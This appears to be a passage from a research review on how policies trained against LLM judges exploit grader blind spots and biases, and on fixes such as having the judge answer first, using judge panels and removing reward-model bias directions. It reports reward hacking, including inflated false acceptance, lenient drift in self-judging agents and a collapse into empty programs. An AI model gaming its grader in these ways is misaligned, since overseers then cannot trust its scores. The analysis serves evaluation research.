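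*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used steering to change a judge's verdicts. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which summary was better. With authorship hidden, steering reversed 97% of the votes in which Llama had wrongly preferred its own summary. A prompt warning it about self-preference reversed none of them.

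Steering also reversed 47% of the votes in which Llama had rightly preferred its own summary with one way of building the vector, and 87% with another. The second vector seems mostly to have pushed the judge toward the other summary, whichever was better. Barzdukas and colleagues built their vectors from biased and unbiased verdicts, not from successful and failed recognition, so their result doesn't show that recognition caused the bias.

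None of these experiments involved a policy trained against the judge. To test for the combined effect, a researcher could weaken a frozen judge's tendency to recognize text as its own, then have it grade wrong answers the policy gave before and after training. If training had exploited recognition, the difference between the two acceptance rates should shrink. The researcher would also need to check that the intervention barely changes verdicts on text the judge doesn't take for its own.

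Behavior alone can't always show whether a judge's errors come from selection or partiality. One judge might accept answers with numbered steps because it overrates numbered steps, and another because it treats them as a sign of its own writing. If neither responds to labels, they could give the same verdict on every possible text, so rewriting the answers wouldn't distinguish them. Asking each judge who wrote the text doesn't settle it either, because a judge may recognize its own writing when asked but not use that information when grading.

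### When the grader changes too

Much of the case for selection depends on the grader being frozen, so it is weaker when developers retrain the grader along with the policy or use the same weights for both. In Zhou's self-play loop, one model both wrote and judged the answers. The loop trained it only to write answers that the judge would accept, but those weight updates could also have changed how it judged. Zhou therefore needed a separate test that kept the untrained judge fixed.

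Developers can run the same check if they save a copy of the grader before training. They can then have the old and new graders each grade the policy's old and new answers. If the old grader accepts more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, the answers have changed in a way that misleads it. If the new grader accepts more of the old wrong answers than the old grader does, the grader has become more lenient. Having both graders grade another model's answers would show whether that leniency is general or only for this policy.

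How a grader changes depends on what it is rewarded for. *PROVE* (2026) reports that agents learning from feedback drift toward accepting work without evidence when accepting earns a higher reward. The drift came from the agents' reflections on earlier episodes. A grader that keeps notes on its past verdicts could therefore become more lenient even if its weights never change.

Rewarding the grader for accuracy removes the incentive to favor the policy but can create another problem. *V₁* (2026) trains one model both to write programs and to judge them, and uses tests to check its judgments. If the training includes comparisons between two wrong programs, the model may collapse into writing empty programs because they are easy to judge correctly. It would then be producing useless programs even though its verdicts were accurate and impartial.

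### Hiding the author or changing the judge

If a grader's scores depend on a stated author or consequence, the obvious fix is to leave that information out. In Chae and colleagues' experiments, the judges' scores rose or fell with the labels, but without labels the judges showed no clear average preference for their own selections.

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't help with a grader's blind spots. Zhou's judge was never given a model's name, and its instructions described the answers as a student's work, but it eventually accepted about nine in ten wrong answers.

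Developers who suspect a judge of favoring its own model family might switch to a judge from another family. Zhou trained a Qwen policy against a Llama judge, and the judge's pass rate still ended 40 percentage points above the true accuracy, compared with 61 points when the policy's own model was the judge. Llama may have been a stricter judge to begin with, which could explain some of the 21-point difference, so the result doesn't show that favoritism caused it.

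### Why a panel makes the same mistakes

Several judges might catch errors that one would miss. Zhou tested this with a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, counting an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The answers came from the policy trained against the Qwen judge alone. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. The average after training was 65% over three runs.

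The Llama judge alone accepted 57% in the detailed run, so adding the other two judges hardly helped. The panel also rejected about 36% of the correct answers.

Panels do poorly when all their members find the same answers plausible. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge alone accepts 50% of the wrong answers. All three accept the same wrong answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if their mistakes were unrelated. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three accept about 73% of them.

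A majority vote has the same weakness. Zhou proves that no voting rule can avoid it if every judge becomes more lenient as answers look more plausible and if an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer.

Judges can also wrongly reject the same answers. Yue and Vance combined five judges in a majority vote and made it as strict as their single judges. The vote still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The two policies trained with it then withheld 85% and 95% of the unseen former-state capitals they knew.

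### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found a much more effective fix for math problems, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before making any comparison and to count the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. When the same judge was only told to solve each problem itself and reject when uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers on a set of 128 problems. With the fix, false acceptance fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer.

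On such a small set, 1.2% is about one wrong answer. But a Llama judge accepted only 3.5% under the same rule. When the Qwen judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the policy's answers, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

The rule works because a judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The Qwen judge could solve 93% of the problems, so its false acceptance rate should have been at most about 7%. When Zhou merely told it to solve the problems, the rate was 71.9%, which suggests that it either wasn't solving them or was letting the policy's answer influence its own. The rule also protects less when the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model might.

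Having the judge answer first helps only if the judge can solve the task. In Zhou's best-of-16 coding test, answering first reduced the gap between the pass rate and the true success rate from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

Zhou also used the judge's independent answers as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's math accuracy stayed roughly flat.

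### Doing without the judge

Yue and Vance replaced the judge with answers the policy gave before training. They sampled 32 of these answers for each training question. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded the policy for giving that answer. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over six combinations of policy and dataset, this method scored 0.2 points lower on a 100-point scale than training with the answer key. The policies withheld about a tenth of the former-state capitals they knew, compared with 82% and 98% after training with the strict Qwen judge.

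This grader doesn't treat some kinds of question differently from others, so it has no tendency to doubt answers about former states that it could pass on. But it does inherit the policy's overconfidence. In one of the six combinations, the policy scored 3.4 points below the answer key because many of its majority answers were wrong. A stricter cutoff fixed this, but choosing the cutoff requires some labeled questions.

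If no independent check is available, developers can reduce the optimization pressure by drawing fewer candidates or stopping training earlier. This limits how many of the grader's errors get selected, but it doesn't correct those errors or reduce any fixed bonus the grader gives the policy.

### Removing a bias from the reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to repair the grader itself. For each bias, they compared responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as short and long versions of a correct answer. The average difference between the reward model's internal activations for the two versions gives a direction *p*, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each activation *h* before the model calculated its reward:

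repaired *h* = *h* − (*p* · *h*) × *p*

In an older reward model, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. It also reduced the bias against expressions of uncertainty in all five models tested, and the effect of answer position in three of them. Applying the repairs together lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The method failed on more complex biases. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models preferred agreeing with it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise judge correctly. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this bias without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

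A preference for the writing style of particular language models was also too entangled with content for this simple repair to remove. Its correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues warn that a policy may receive inflated rewards if its reward model favors the style of the policy's base model. That bias is close to the recognition problem and would be the hardest to diagnose from behavior.

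Repairs can also overcorrect. Some newer reward models, trained on data meant to remove a preference for long answers, sometimes prefer short wrong answers to long correct ones. Testing a repaired grader only on old outputs could miss this, so developers should also train a new policy against the grader and check that policy's outputs.

### Does the cause matter if the error is the same?

For any single output, a false acceptance does the same damage whatever caused it, and some repairs work without a diagnosis. For example, a math judge that must first answer the problem itself, and then accept only responses that match its answer, has little opportunity to favor an author or be misled by a tidy layout.

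Many tasks have no answer that a judge can match so exactly, and on those tasks a wrong diagnosis can lead to a fix that doesn't remove the error. If someone blamed family favoritism for Zhou's results and switched to the Llama judge, a 40-point gap would remain. Mistaking a fixed bonus for selection could lead someone to stop using best-of-n entirely, which would not reduce the bonus at all.

A wrong diagnosis can also lead people to repair the wrong judge. In Roytburg and colleagues' coding comparisons, Qwen2.5-3B voted for its own wrong programs 50% of the time, the highest rate among 11 judges. But it voted for other models' wrong programs just as often, so it needed better judgment rather than less self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong programs 26% of the time, one of the lowest rates, but this was 10 points above its rate for other models' wrong programs, the largest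 gap among the judges. Roytburg and colleagues warn that repairs aimed at the uncorrected rates "risk catching the wrong culprit".

The cause also affects how the grader will score outputs that nobody has optimized. Yue and Vance's hash grader was unusually lenient toward its policy only on the training questions. It would treat all models alike on new questions, but a developer who mistook its leniency for favoritism might refuse to use it to compare the policy with other models on them. A partial grader would still give its favored author higher scores than deserved, as in the invented two-by-two example. Correcting a comparison made with that grader would require removing the bias, even if neither model had trained against it.
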